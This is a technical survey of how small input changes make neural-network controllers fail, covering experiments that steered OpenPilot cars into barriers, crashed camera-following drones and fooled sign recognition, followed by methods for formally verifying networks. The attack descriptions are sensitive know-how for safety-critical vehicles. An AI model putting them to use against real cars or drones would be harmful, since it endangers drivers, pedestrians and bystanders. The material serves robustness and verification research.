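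Gaps in the data do not fully explain the effect either. Salvatore and colleagues cite earlier work that also found adversarial inputs among realistic pictures.

The geometry of high-dimensional spaces may also place errors close to typical inputs, even when errors are very rare. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) proved this for an artificial dataset with many dimensions. On that dataset, any model's error rate sets an upper limit on the average distance from an input to the nearest error. If real camera images behave similarly, a network could have an error rate too low for any practical test to detect and still have an error very close to most of its inputs.

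Salvatore and colleagues measured this crowding in trained networks by estimating the size of the region that a network confidently assigns to one class, such as "cat". For a standard network, the region extended in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions, so nearly every picture lies close to it, including pictures of dogs and trucks. Across 18 networks, those that better resisted small changes had regions with fewer dimensions. Even the most robust network's regions had about 250 dimensions, compared with about 10 for real photographs on the same measure. The link between dimensions and robustness is a correlation, because nobody changed the number of dimensions directly to see whether robustness changed.

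Nearly all of this evidence comes from image classifiers. It probably applies to controllers that use cameras, which have just as many inputs. It applies much less to a cruise-control network with five inputs, because there are few changes to add up and engineers can cover the whole input range fairly densely with training data. But a small network's output can still change sharply for some inputs, because each layer can amplify the change from the one before.

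### Measuring sensitivity with the Lipschitz constant

The Lipschitz constant of a network over a region is the greatest ratio of output change to input change between any two inputs there. In symbols, it is the smallest number L for which

‖N(x′) − N(x)‖ ≤ L‖x′ − x‖ for all x and x′ in the region,

where ‖ ‖ means length, the square root of the sum of squares. For the sum in the 100-input neuron, L is the length of its list of weights, √100 × 0.5 = 5. The aligned and random changes both have length √100 × 0.02 = 0.2, so neither can shift the sum by more than 5 × 0.2 = 1.0. The aligned change reaches that limit, and the random one typically gets a tenth of the way.

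For a whole network, Szegedy and colleagues bounded L one layer at a time. A layer's gain is the most that its weights can stretch a change. The biases don't matter, because they are the same for both inputs, and ReLU never makes a difference between two values larger. A change of size δ is therefore at most L₁δ after the first layer and L₂L₁δ after the second. For k layers,

L ≤ L₁ × L₂ × … × Lₖ.

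If each of six layers can amplify a change by up to 3 times, together they can amplify it by up to 3⁶ = 729 times, so an input change of 0.01 could in principle move the output by 7.29. Szegedy and colleagues calculated limits between 2.75 and 11 for the eight weight layers of AlexNet, an early image classifier, and these multiply to about 790,000. They stressed that a large limit doesn't prove that harmful inputs exist, though a small enough one rules them out.

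The product is usually much larger than the true constant. It assumes that the change reaches each layer in exactly the direction that layer stretches most, but the change leaving one layer rarely points that way for the next. It also ignores the fact that some neurons are off and pass nothing on. According to *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025), the product is a valid bound for any neuron function with a slope between −1 and 1, so it makes no use of ReLU's narrower range of slopes.

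The two-neuron network that computes |x| has a Lipschitz constant of L = 1, because its output never changes by more than its input does. Each of its two layers has a gain of √2, so the layer-by-layer bound is 2. *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (2018) shows that no choice of weights can bring this bound below 2 for this function. The bound is too high because it includes both neurons' contributions, although only one neuron is active at a time.

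Calculating the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, as *Optimal Deep Nonparametric Regression with Uniformly Bounded Lipschitz Constants* (2026) notes, so no known method is fast for every large network. A bound for a small region around one input is often more useful, because the slopes there can be far below the global limit, as the textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) also notes. Tests give a lower bound on the constant, because the ratio of output change to input change between any two tested inputs can't exceed it.

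An engineer can read the sensitivity of a linear controller, u = −Kx, from K. Suppose a car steers using its sideways offset and its heading error, and K is (0.1, 0.8). An error of 0.05 metres in the offset changes the steering angle by 0.005 radians, wherever the car is. If the heading is also wrong by 0.01 radians, the total change is at most 0.013 radians. Linear controllers aren't necessarily robust, since the classifier for 3s and 7s was also linear, but an engineer can see their weakness in advance. A ReLU network has a different K on each linear piece, and far too many pieces for an engineer to read them all.

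### Why a small change can switch the command

Some controllers compute a score for each possible command and select the best one. Their scores can change smoothly while the command switches abruptly. Suppose an ACAS Xu network, which selects the lowest score, gives these scores when an intruder is almost directly ahead:

strong left = 10 + 0.1θ, strong right = 10 − 0.1θ,

where θ is the intruder's direction in degrees, positive if it is to the left. At θ = −0.1, strong left wins by 9.99 to 10.01. At θ = 0.1, strong right wins by the same margin. Each score has changed by only 0.02, but the command has gone from turning left at 3 degrees a second to turning right at 3 degrees a second.

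The scores have a finite Lipschitz constant, but the turn rate doesn't, because two inputs on either side of θ = 0 can be arbitrarily close and still produce opposite turns. If the best score leads the next by g, and no score can change by more than L times the input change, then an input change smaller than g/(2L) can't alter the command. This guarantees nothing when the top two scores are equal, and with a lead of 1 and L = 729, it covers only input changes below about 0.0007.

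Switching can be correct, since an aircraft meeting another head-on has to turn one way or the other, and the original tables also switch. But the network may switch in the wrong place. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) points out that a wrong advisory could send an aircraft toward the intruder. The networks match the tables poorly on turns, which Boniol and colleagues link to the narrow shape and complicated borders of the regions for different turns. Sensor noise near a border could also make the advisory alternate between left and right, so the turns partly cancel out.

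In reinforcement learning, even the correct scores may jump between nearly identical states. In Q-learning, a common method, each score is a prediction of the total future reward after a given command. A tiny difference in the starting state can lead to a different choice at some later step, and from there to a very different outcome. *Is Q-learning an Ill-posed Problem?* (2025) found such jumps in the simple task of balancing a pole on a cart. A network with continuous outputs can't reproduce a jump exactly, so it can rank the commands wrongly near the jump, and several poor choices in a row can make the pole fall. When the controller chose commands at random 5% of the time, the jumps became smaller but did not disappear.

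## What have experiments on driving, flight and robot control shown?

Researchers have used altered or unusual inputs to make neural network controllers steer cars into obstacles, bring drones within arm's reach of a person and send robot arms to the wrong place. In other experiments, the network gave a wrong output but the vehicle still behaved correctly. The outcome often depends on how the rest of the closed loop responds to the error.

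### When a wrong output becomes an accident

A single wrong output often does little harm, because the machine being controlled responds slowly and the controller soon receives a new measurement. In *Dirty Road Can Attack*, Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020) calculated the effect of one wrong output on lane centring, a driver-assistance function that steers a car along the middle of its lane. Their system could change the steering angle by at most 0.25 degrees every 10 milliseconds. Even if the network misreads one camera image so badly that the system calls for a 90-degree turn, the angle changes by only 1.25 degrees before the next image arrives. At 45 mph, that moves the car sideways by at most 0.3 millimetres, and the system steers it back if the network reads the next image correctly.

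A run of wrong outputs does far more damage. Each one adds to the steering angle, the angle keeps turning the car, and the sideways movement grows roughly with the cube of the time. If one wrong image moves the car 0.3 millimetres, then n in a row, all in the same direction and at constant speed, move it about

0.3 × n(n + 1)(2n + 1)/6 millimetres.

At 20 images a second, one second of errors moves the car about 860 millimetres sideways. A typical car on a US highway leaves its lane after moving 735 millimetres, and Sato and colleagues give 2.5 seconds as a driver's average reaction time.

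The effect of an error also depends on when the network corrects it. A car travelling at 30 mph needs about 15 metres to stop, so it can still stop at the line if its network misses a stop sign at 40 metres but detects it at 20. If the network first detects the sign at 10 metres, the car cannot stop before the line.

Drones are less able to recover from bad commands. In *ASGARD*, Salehi and Pattabiraman (2026) corrupted the commands of a learned drone controller after the network had produced them, so the errors did not come from the network itself. The drone completed 40% of its missions and crashed in 47% when one of the four commands was corrupted, and it completed no missions when all four were.

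### Video games and simulated sports

The first experiments on learned controllers used video games. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) used three reinforcement learning methods to train networks to play four Atari games, then altered the pictures the networks received. When they knew a network's weights (white-box access), changing each pixel by at most 0.001, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, often cut the average score over ten runs by half or more. They also tried black-box attacks, preparing the altered pictures on a different network because they did not know the weights of the one they were attacking. These attacks lowered scores less, but still significantly in most games.

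An ordinary digital image stores brightness in steps of about 0.004, so it cannot record a change of 0.001. An attacker would have to alter the numbers inside the computer after the camera had captured the image. The experiment therefore revealed a weakness in the networks but did not show that anyone could exploit it from outside the computer.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, showed that an attack can work without tampering. They took simulated humanoid robots that had learned to compete one-on-one and trained new opponents to beat them. The new opponents could act only by moving their own bodies, and the researchers had no access to the original robots' weights. In one game, a runner tries to cross a line and a blocker tries to stop it. Across 1,000 games, a normal blocker won 47% of the time, while the new blocker won 86% without ever standing up.

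The new blocker won because of what the runner observed. When the researchers hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner won 99% of its games against the new blocker, although it did worse than before against a normal one. Unfamiliarity alone did not explain the result, since blockers that moved at random or lay still won less than 1% of the time. The method was less reliable in a sumo game, where a robot loses if it falls. The new opponents beat only one of three robots more often than normal opponents did. Four-legged robots, which have fewer joints to observe, were also much less vulnerable than humanoids. This fits the idea that small harmful effects have more chances to add up when there are many inputs.

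### Steering a car out of its lane

Sato and colleagues tested the lane-centring function of OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system that people use on real roads. They had full knowledge of its network. In 80 scenarios based on recordings of real drives, an altered patch of road surface made the car leave its lane at least 97.5% of the time, after 0.9 seconds or less on average. They then used a driving simulator with a concrete barrier beside a highway and an oncoming truck on a local road. On each road, the car started ten times from each of 18 positions, and it hit the barrier or truck in all 360 runs.

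The researchers also drove a real Toyota Camry at about 28 mph past cardboard boxes just outside its lane. The car hit the boxes in all ten trials with the attack and in none of the ten without it. In this test, they inserted false lane readings into the software at the network's output instead of altering the road surface. They tested a printed road surface separately, at one-twelfth scale, with a stationary camera. The resulting steering command was within 5% of their prediction. No experiment ran the whole sequence from a real road to a real collision, partly because the researchers had no private test track.

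The Camry's other safety features did not help. The lane departure warning did not sound because it used the same false lane readings. The collision warning sounded in five of the ten trials, on average 0.46 seconds before impact, and automatic emergency braking never activated. According to the car's manual, the braking system activates only when a collision is extremely likely. A second safety feature adds little protection if it depends on the same network or acts only at the last moment.

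### Learned driving policies

OpenPilot's network finds the lane, and conventional software calculates the steering. In newer systems, a network often chooses the command or planned path. *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (Fan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested networks that choose the command on a simulated left turn across oncoming traffic. The network received about 20 numbers describing its own car's motion and the six nearest vehicles, and returned an acceleration. The attacker could alter those numbers directly and had access to the network's gradients. Each test covered 200 attempts at the turn.

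Two policies, trained with the common methods PPO and SAC, never collided without an attack. With a perturbation bound of 0.01, the PPO policy collided in 59% of attempts on average, with wide variation, and the SAC policy in only 0.6%. At 0.05, the rates were 99% for PPO and 93.5% for SAC. Ordinary testing would have shown no difference in safety between the two policies. Neither policy used camera images, so the results also weaken the hope that a controller with a few named inputs is safe from small changes.

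In one attempt that Fan and colleagues followed step by step, the changes in acceleration had little immediate effect but added up, and the unprotected policies collided between steps 15 and 20, while crossing the intersection. Random noise changed acceleration moderately, which the researchers expected to make the ride more unpleasant than dangerous. Policies trained against an attacker had far fewer collisions at the larger bounds.

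Camera-based planners have similar problems. *Off the Rails* (2026) tested several on NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded drives, by adding a simulated printed pattern to the scene. On one recording, the collision rate of the DiffusionDrive planner rose from 16.7% to 33.3%, and another planner's rose from 8.3% to 25%. These percentages are all multiples of one-twelfth, so they may reflect only a dozen scenes. The result across all the recordings is more convincing, with DiffusionDrive coming dangerously close to a collision in 22.8% of cases, compared with 4.9% without the pattern.

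An attack can also succeed without a crash. *Beyond Crash* (2026) describes a simulator test in which another vehicle showed images to a camera-guided car and led it to a destination the attacker had chosen. This worked for 34 of 39 pairs of intended and false routes, while both cars obeyed traffic rules. The researchers also used a small physical car. A monitor that checks only for imminent collisions or broken traffic rules would probably miss this failure, because each manoeuvre can look normal.

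Other drivers can make a driving system fail without showing its camera anything false, much as Gleave and colleagues' blocker made its opponent fail. *Driving in Corner Case* (2025) tested learned driving systems in simulated traffic with aggressive cars, and the systems' scores fell notably. In one case, a system called UniAD planned a path that began to swerve away from another car but still hit it. It is harder to tell how much the network is to blame for these failures, because even a perfect driver could not avoid a crash after some aggressive manoeuvres.

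### Failures without an attacker

A controller can also fail when someone moves a camera or changes the height of a table. The best measurements of this come from tests of vision-language-action models, the instruction-following robot policies that Grant and colleagues studied. Many of these tests use LIBERO, a standard set of simulated household tasks. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) made 10,030 variants of the LIBERO tasks by changing the camera position, the robot's starting pose, the lighting, the background, the layout, the wording of the instruction or the sensor noise.

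*RoboSeed* (2026) tested a model called ABot-M0, which completed 96.75% of the standard tasks but only 80.03% of the variants. A newer model, described in *E0.5* (2026), did better on the same variants without further training:

| Change | ABot-M0 | E0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,030 variants | 80.03% | 88.78% |
| Robot's starting pose | 60.77% | 83.74% |
| Camera viewpoint | 65.67% | 84.37% |
| Lighting | 94.92% | 98.51% |

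Both models performed well under new lighting, which can change every pixel, but worse with a new viewpoint or starting pose. In *LIBERO-Plus*, models often got an object's location wrong after the camera moved. This is consistent with Grant and colleagues' evidence that such policies may represent places more than objects.

Larger changes cause more failures. *LIBERO-RIG* (2026) kept the tasks the same and changed only the robot's hardware and setup, including the camera mounting, calibration, control rate, table height and gripper pads. It tested nine recent models, with 500 attempts for each condition. Their combined success rate was 93.2% at first, 76.7% at the middle level of change and 50.9% at the highest. Training on altered images did not help with faults that left the images unchanged, such as a wrong control rate.

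A tester can't assume that a controller which passes at one level of difficulty will pass at every easier one. In *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), a model called GR00T N1.7 succeeded in 63% of attempts when the camera had moved slightly and in 29% when it had moved a lot. Its success rate also fell from 61% with the mildest typing errors in the instruction to 42.5% with the worst. But it rose from 72% to 81.5% as the test added more distracting objects.

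A failure in these benchmarks usually means an unfinished task, which may be harmless. An arm that misses a cup by ten centimetres wastes time, but the same error next to a person's hand could cause an injury. The benchmarks do not distinguish harmless failures from dangerous ones, so their failure rates do not measure how often accidents would happen.

The best-documented case on public roads is the death of a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. An experimental Uber car, driving itself at night, hit a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that the driving system had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Its label for her switched between vehicle, bicycle and "other", and each time the label changed, the software stopped using her earlier movements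 to predict her path. The board also found that the design did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

The board gave the probable cause as the safety driver's failure to watch the road while distracted by a phone, not the classification errors, and listed Uber's inadequate safety management among the contributing factors. The program was also designed to discard the pedestrian's earlier movements when her label changed, so a different program might have tolerated the same changing labels. The crash is evidence that an unusual input can make a whole driving system fail, but it does not show how much of the fault lay in any learned component.

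### Do attacks work on deployed systems?

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that altered signs consistently fooled one commercial car's sign recognition in real driving, even though the researchers had no access to the system's internal workings. Critics of research on such attacks argue that those developed in the laboratory often fail against real products, because an altered object looks different at every distance and in every light, tracking software can ignore brief errors, and another sensor may contradict the camera. The 2019 attack did work on a real product, but a test of one car can't show how common the weakness is.

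Four years later, a simulation strongly supported the critics. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) filmed altered stop signs on a real road and measured how often image-recognition networks missed them at each distance. They then fed these rates into a simulated car with its own tracking, planning and control software. Four of the five attacks made the network miss the sign in 41–71% of images overall, but the car never ran a stop sign in 150 runs at 25 to 35 mph.

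The car was safe because the attacks failed at the distances where it needed to detect the sign. Under one attack, the network still found the sign in 90% of images at 15–20 metres, just before the car had to start braking from 30 mph. The tracking software needed only some of those images to register the sign. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites this result as a reason to test attacks on hardware with the control loop running.

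But when Wang and colleagues designed another attack that took the whole driving system into account, the rate of stop-sign violations rose by around 70%. The 150 safe runs therefore show that the attacks used in them were badly matched to the car, not that tracking protects it in general.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested published attacks on four commercial car models from 2023 and 2024, with only black-box access. They tried attacks on stop signs and 25 mph signs in 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, three times each. The attack worked every time in two combinations, both involving stop signs and the same car model, and never worked in the other 28. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in black-box tests in the papers that introduced the attacks.

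The researchers found a possible reason in the way the cars remember signs. Three of the four models needed to detect a sign for only one second, then remembered it for at least a minute, until the car had passed its position. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to succeed at every moment when the network might detect it. Suppose there are n such moments and the attack succeeds at each with probability q, independently of the others. The chance of hiding the sign throughout is

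qⁿ.

If a car remembers the signs it detects, an attacker trying to hide a real sign must succeed at every moment. With a 90% chance of success at each of ten independent moments, the chance of hiding the sign throughout is only 35%. The same memory helps an attacker who wants the car to detect a sign that isn't there, because one success is enough. Even with a 10% chance at each moment, the attacker has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten. Wang and colleagues did not test false signs on the four cars.

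Memory can't be the whole explanation, because the one car model without it resisted all six attacks it faced, and the only model the attacks fooled had this memory. The cars' networks may also differ too much from the ones the researchers had prepared the signs for.

The test conditions also limit what the results show about safety. All the tests took place on sunny afternoons in an empty rooftop car park at 5 mph. At that speed, a car takes about 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres to a sign, compared with 4.5 seconds at 25 mph, so its network has far more chances to detect the sign. An attack counted as successful if the car failed to display the sign to the driver when it should have done so. The tests did not show what a car would do if it used the sign to control its own speed.

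Commercial drones did worse. *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) tested three consumer models that follow a person by camera, again with black-box access, using a printed pattern that the person carried. Each model made ten flights. The DJI Mini 4 Pro started 12 metres away and came within 9 metres in six flights and within 6 metres in three, but it never crashed. The DJI Neo and HoverAir X1 normally follow at about 2 metres. The Neo crashed in six flights and the HoverAir in eight. These rates are rough because each model made so few flights. Eight crashes in ten flights is consistent with a true crash rate anywhere from about 44% to 97%.

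The drones' control loop made the error worse. The drones maintain their distance from a person by keeping the person's outline the same size in the picture. If the network reports an outline that is too small, the drone flies closer, as it would if the person were moving away. In the stop-sign simulation, one correct detection could undo many errors, but here the drone kept approaching for as long as the error lasted. Xie and colleagues suspect that the two lighter drones lack tracking checks that the Mini 4 Pro has.

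The drone results also partly support the critics. Only one of the researchers' printed patterns worked on the commercial models. On tracking networks that the researchers knew completely, the best patterns worked every time, from starting distances of 6 to 12 metres. But in those tests, a person carried the drone forward along the ground as its tracking output changed, so the tests did not include the dynamics of real flight.

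It is still unclear whether bright sun weakens a printed pattern's effect on lane centring. Sato and colleagues measured similar steering errors on a miniature road under 12 lighting conditions, but the brightest was 1,210 lux, equivalent to an overcast midday. The car-park tests took place at 25,000 to 30,000 lux.

There is even less evidence on sensor fusion. Sato and colleagues suggested, but did not test, checking the camera's lane readings against a detailed map or lidar, which measures distance with laser light. They noted that driver-assistance systems on sale at the time generally used neither. The commercial experiments covered sign displays and camera-guided drones, so they provide little evidence about driverless taxis that combine several kinds of sensor.

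As the critics say, an attack prepared on one network often fails on a product that uses a different one, and a network's error rate doesn't reliably predict how often a vehicle will crash. But the drones crashed even though the researchers had no access to their software. A manufacturer therefore can't treat the failure of published attacks as proof that its product is safe, especially if an attacker could buy the product and study it.

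## Can a network be proved never to give a forbidden output?

For some networks and specifications, a program called a verifier can prove that no input in a given range leads to a forbidden output. The proof covers individual outputs, but not how a car or aircraft controlled by the network behaves over time.

### Stating the problem

A proof needs two sets: X, the inputs it should cover, and Y, the acceptable outputs. A network N meets the specification if

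N(x) ∈ Y for every x in X.

Katz and colleagues wrote ten specifications, which they called properties, for the ACAS Xu networks. In property 3, X contains every encounter in which

- the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away
- it is within 0.06 radians (3.4 degrees) of straight ahead
- it is flying almost directly towards the aircraft
- the aircraft flies at 980 feet a second or more, and the intruder at 960 or more.

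Y contains every list of five scores in which "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest (winning) score.

A verifier looks for a counterexample, an input in X whose output is outside Y. Here, that means an encounter in which the score for "clear of conflict" is no higher than each of the other four scores, which can be written as four simple inequalities. If the verifier finds a counterexample, anyone can check it by running the network on it once. The verifier proves the property if it shows that no counterexample exists.

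A verifier is sound if it never declares an unsafe network safe, and complete if it always reaches a verdict given enough time, which can be longer than anyone is willing to wait. A program that runs a million tests and declares the network safe if none fail always reaches a verdict, but it isn't sound. A Lipschitz bound is sound but incomplete, because a large bound doesn't show whether the network is safe. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) includes a verifier called PyRAT, which its developers describe as sound and, for ReLU networks, complete.

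### Why the problem is hard

If each neuron in a network is fixed as on or off, a computer can quickly search for a counterexample by solving a set of linear equations and inequalities, but an ACAS Xu network has up to 2³⁰⁰ on-off combinations.

Katz and colleagues showed that deciding whether a ReLU network can ever give a forbidden output is NP-complete. A counterexample is quick to check once found, but a method that could always find one quickly would also quickly solve many other problems that have no known fast solution.

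Their argument turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. The puzzle has a set of true-or-false variables and a list of n conditions. Each condition names three variables or their opposites, and at least one of the three must be true. Write 1 for true and 0 for false, so that the opposite of x is 1 − x. For a condition with the values q₁, q₂ and q₃, a single ReLU neuron is enough to compute

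y = 1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)).

If all three values are 0, then y = 0. If at least one is 1, the maximum is 0, so y = 1. The network adds up y over all the conditions, so its output is n only if the inputs satisfy every condition. A verifier that could quickly decide whether the output can reach n would therefore solve the puzzle quickly.

The network's inputs can be any numbers from 0 to 1, so the argument also has to exclude the values in between. If every input were 0.5, each condition would add up to 1.5 and count as satisfied. The expression printed in the paper for this step does not exclude 0.5, but it is easy to replace with x − max(0, 2x − 1), which equals x up to 0.5 and 1 − x after that. Requiring this expression to be 0 leaves only x = 0 and x = 1.

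NP-completeness describes the worst case. In many practical questions, most neurons stay either on or off for every input in X, and a verifier that can detect this has far fewer combinations to check.

### Reluplex

Before 2017, verifiers designed for neural networks could handle only very small ones, such as a network with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. Katz and colleagues' program, Reluplex, could handle 300 neurons because it avoids most of the on-off choices. It extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for linear problems that starts from trial values and repeatedly corrects any that are out of range. Reluplex gives each neuron two variables, one for the sum going in and one for the value coming out, and allows the two to be temporarily inconsistent.

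The paper's worked example uses the two-neuron network that computes |x|. The sums going into the neurons are a = x and b = −x, the values coming out are a′ and b′, and the output is y = a′ + b′. The question is whether y can be between 0.5 and 1 when x is between 0 and 1. Every variable starts at 0.

1. The output y is too low, so Reluplex raises it to 0.5.
2. Now a′ + b′ no longer equals y, so it raises a′ to 0.5.
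3. The value a′ should equal max(0, a), but a is still 0, so it raises a to 0.5.
4. Because a must equal x, it sets x to 0.5.
5. Because b must equal −x, it sets b to −0.5. The value b′ is already correct, since max(0, −0.5) = 0.

All the equations now hold, so the answer is yes, at x = 0.5. Reluplex did not have to try the on and off cases separately for either neuron.

On harder questions, one correction can keep undoing another. After correcting the same neuron five times, Reluplex splits the problem into two cases, one with the neuron on and one with it off. It also records the lowest and highest possible value of each variable, and narrows these ranges as it works. If a neuron's sum can't fall below zero, the neuron must be on and needs no split. In the ACAS Xu tests, splitting on about 10% of the neurons was often enough to settle all the others.

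The researchers compared Reluplex with five general-purpose solvers on eight simple questions about these networks, with a four-hour limit. Two solvers answered none, two answered two each, and the best answered three. Reluplex answered all eight, each in 93 seconds or less.

### What Reluplex proved about ACAS Xu

The ten properties were much harder. The times below are totals for all the networks on which Reluplex reached a verdict.

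| Property | Networks | Result in 2017 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant and much slower intruder: score for "clear of conflict" is at most 1,500 | 45 | Proved for 41, timed out on 4 | 110 hours |
| 2. Same encounters: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, failed on 35 | 23 hours |
| 3. Intruder close, ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all | 7.8 hours |
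| 4. Intruder close, ahead and moving away more slowly: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all | 3.5 hours |
| 5. Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5.4 hours |
| 6. Intruder far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 50 hours |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | Failed | 11 hours |
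| 9. Intruder nearby after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | Proved | 28 hours |
| 10. Intruder far away, in a different network: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 5.5 hours |

Of the 171 combinations of property and network, Reluplex proved the property for 130, found counterexamples for 36 and timed out on five. The proofs and counterexamples took about ten days of computing.

Katz and colleagues treated the failure of property 8 as a fault in the network. The counterexample was an encounter in which the network's output differed from the original lookup table's. Simulations had already revealed this discrepancy, and the researchers planned to correct it by retraining.

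Property 2 failed on 35 networks, but this behaviour was judged acceptable. The networks strongly favour repeating the previous advisory, and the property applied only to networks for which that advisory was a turn, so such a network may rank "clear of conflict" last even when the intruder is more than ten miles away. This explanation is plausible, but if engineers could excuse any failure, almost every network would pass, so a regulator would probably want to see the reasoning.

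Some of the proofs also cover less than their short descriptions suggest. In property 3, the aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet a second or more, so even from 1,800 feet they meet in less than a second. A strong turn would change an aircraft's heading by less than 3 degrees in that time. The proof therefore rules out a clearly wrong advisory only in situations where even the correct advisory could hardly help.

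The researchers also tested whether small input changes could switch the advisory, using five inputs to one of the networks and five bounds on the size of the change. For one input, Reluplex found a change that switched the advisory within a bound of 0.05 and proved that none existed within 0.025. For another, it proved that the advisory stayed the same within every bound, but the proof time rose from 6 seconds at 0.01 to 14,560 seconds (about four hours) at 0.1. A larger bound allows more neurons to switch on or off, so there are more cases to check.

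A stronger guarantee would cover small changes to every possible input. Proving it requires two copies of the network, one for the original input and one for the altered input, which doubles the number of neurons. With Reluplex, this worked only for small networks.

### Linear bounds and splitting

Many newer verifiers start by calculating an over-approximation, a range that is guaranteed to contain every output the network can produce but may also include some it can't. If the whole range is acceptable, the network is safe. The leading example of these verifiers is α,β-CROWN, which *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains for control engineers.

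The simplest ranges are interval bounds. The |x| network from earlier computes y = max(0, x) + max(0, −x). When x is between −1 and 1, each neuron's output is between 0 and 1, so interval bounds give y a maximum of 2. The true maximum is 1. The interval bound is too high because it allows both neurons to output 1 at the same time, which is impossible for any single x.

Linear bound propagation avoids this by writing each bound as a formula in x. If a neuron's sum z ranges from ℓ to u, with ℓ below zero and u above it, the graph of max(0, z) never rises above the straight line between its two ends:

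max(0, z) ≤ u(z − ℓ)/(u − ℓ).

For a range from −1 to 1, the right-hand side is (z + 1)/2. Putting in z = x for one neuron and z = −x for the other gives

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (−x + 1)/2 = 1.

The x terms cancel, and the bound is exact. Splitting the range at 0 gives the same answer. When x is positive, only the first neuron is on and y = x, and when x is negative, only the second is on and y = −x, so y is at most 1 in both halves.

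The verifier also needs lower bounds, for which it can use max(0, z) ≥ αz with any slope α from 0 to 1. A slope of 1 for the first neuron and 0 for the second gives y ≥ x, where x can be as low as −1, while a slope of ½ for both gives y ≥ 0, which is exact. The α in the program's name refers to a step that automatically adjusts the bounds to make them as tight as possible.

For other networks, linear bounds are not enough. Consider

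g = max(0, x) − 2 max(0, x − 0.5), with x between −1 and 1.

The highest value of g is 0.5, at x = 0.5. Suppose the specification forbids any output above 0.6. At x = 0.5, the second neuron contributes nothing, but the line above the first neuron's graph is at (0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.75. No choice of slope brings the bound below 0.75, so the verifier can't determine whether the network is safe.

The verifier then splits on the first neuron. If that neuron is off, x is at most 0, the second neuron is off too, and g = 0. If it is on, its output is exactly x, and a slope of ½ for the second neuron gives

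g ≤ x − 2 × ½ × (x − 0.5) = 0.5.

Both results are below 0.6, so one split completes the proof.

For larger networks, α,β-CROWN follows the same steps. It first turns the specification into a condition F(x) > 0 (here, F = 0.6 − g would do). It then works through the network to find numbers a₁, a₂, …, aₙ and b for which

F(x) ≥ a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + aₙxₙ + b

holds for every x in the allowed ranges. The right-hand side is easy to minimise, by setting each input with a positive coefficient to its lowest value and each input with a negative coefficient to its highest. If the minimum is above zero, the proof is finished. If not, the verifier splits the problem, calculates new bounds for each part, and continues only with the parts it hasn't settled. This method is called branch and bound.

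A verifier can split the range of an input or the on-off states of a neuron. Halving the ranges of all five ACAS Xu inputs makes only 32 parts, but halving the range of every pixel in a photograph would make too many to check, so verifiers for image networks usually split on neurons. The β in α,β-CROWN refers to how it includes these on-off decisions in its bounds. Li and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN can process tens of thousands of parts at once on a graphics processor.

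### How good verifiers are now

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a yearly contest between verification programs. The organisers run all the programs on rented computers of equal cost. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, a wrong answer loses 150 points, and a timeout scores nothing.

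The ACAS Xu part has 186 questions, because it applies properties 1 to 4 to all 45 networks and each of the other six properties to a single network. The time limit was 116 seconds per question. Three verifiers, α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and the newcomer Vibecheck, answered all 186, proving the property in 139 cases and finding a counterexample in 47.

Going by the order of the published results, α,β-CROWN took 2.24 seconds on property 9, compared with Reluplex's 28 hours. Vibecheck proved property 6 in 8.4 seconds, compared with Reluplex's 50 hours. Property 1, on which Reluplex had timed out four times, holds for all 45 networks. Reluplex's only other timeout was on property 7, which is false. α,β-CROWN found a counterexample in 0.37 seconds. Property 2 fails on 34 of the original 36 networks in the new results but on 35 in the 2017 results, so one of the 2017 verdicts was probably wrong.

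Better methods account for only part of this progress, because the newer programs also ran on graphics processors and their developers have had years to tune them on these networks. But branch and bound clearly matters. The organisers' baseline program, SuperSimple, searches for counterexamples and calculates linear bounds but never splits the problem into smaller ones, and it answered only 92 of the 186 questions.

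The main track had 24 sets of questions on many kinds of network, and each set was worth up to 100 points. These are the four leading verifiers:

| Verifier | Score out of 2,400 | Correct answers out of 3,373 |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 |

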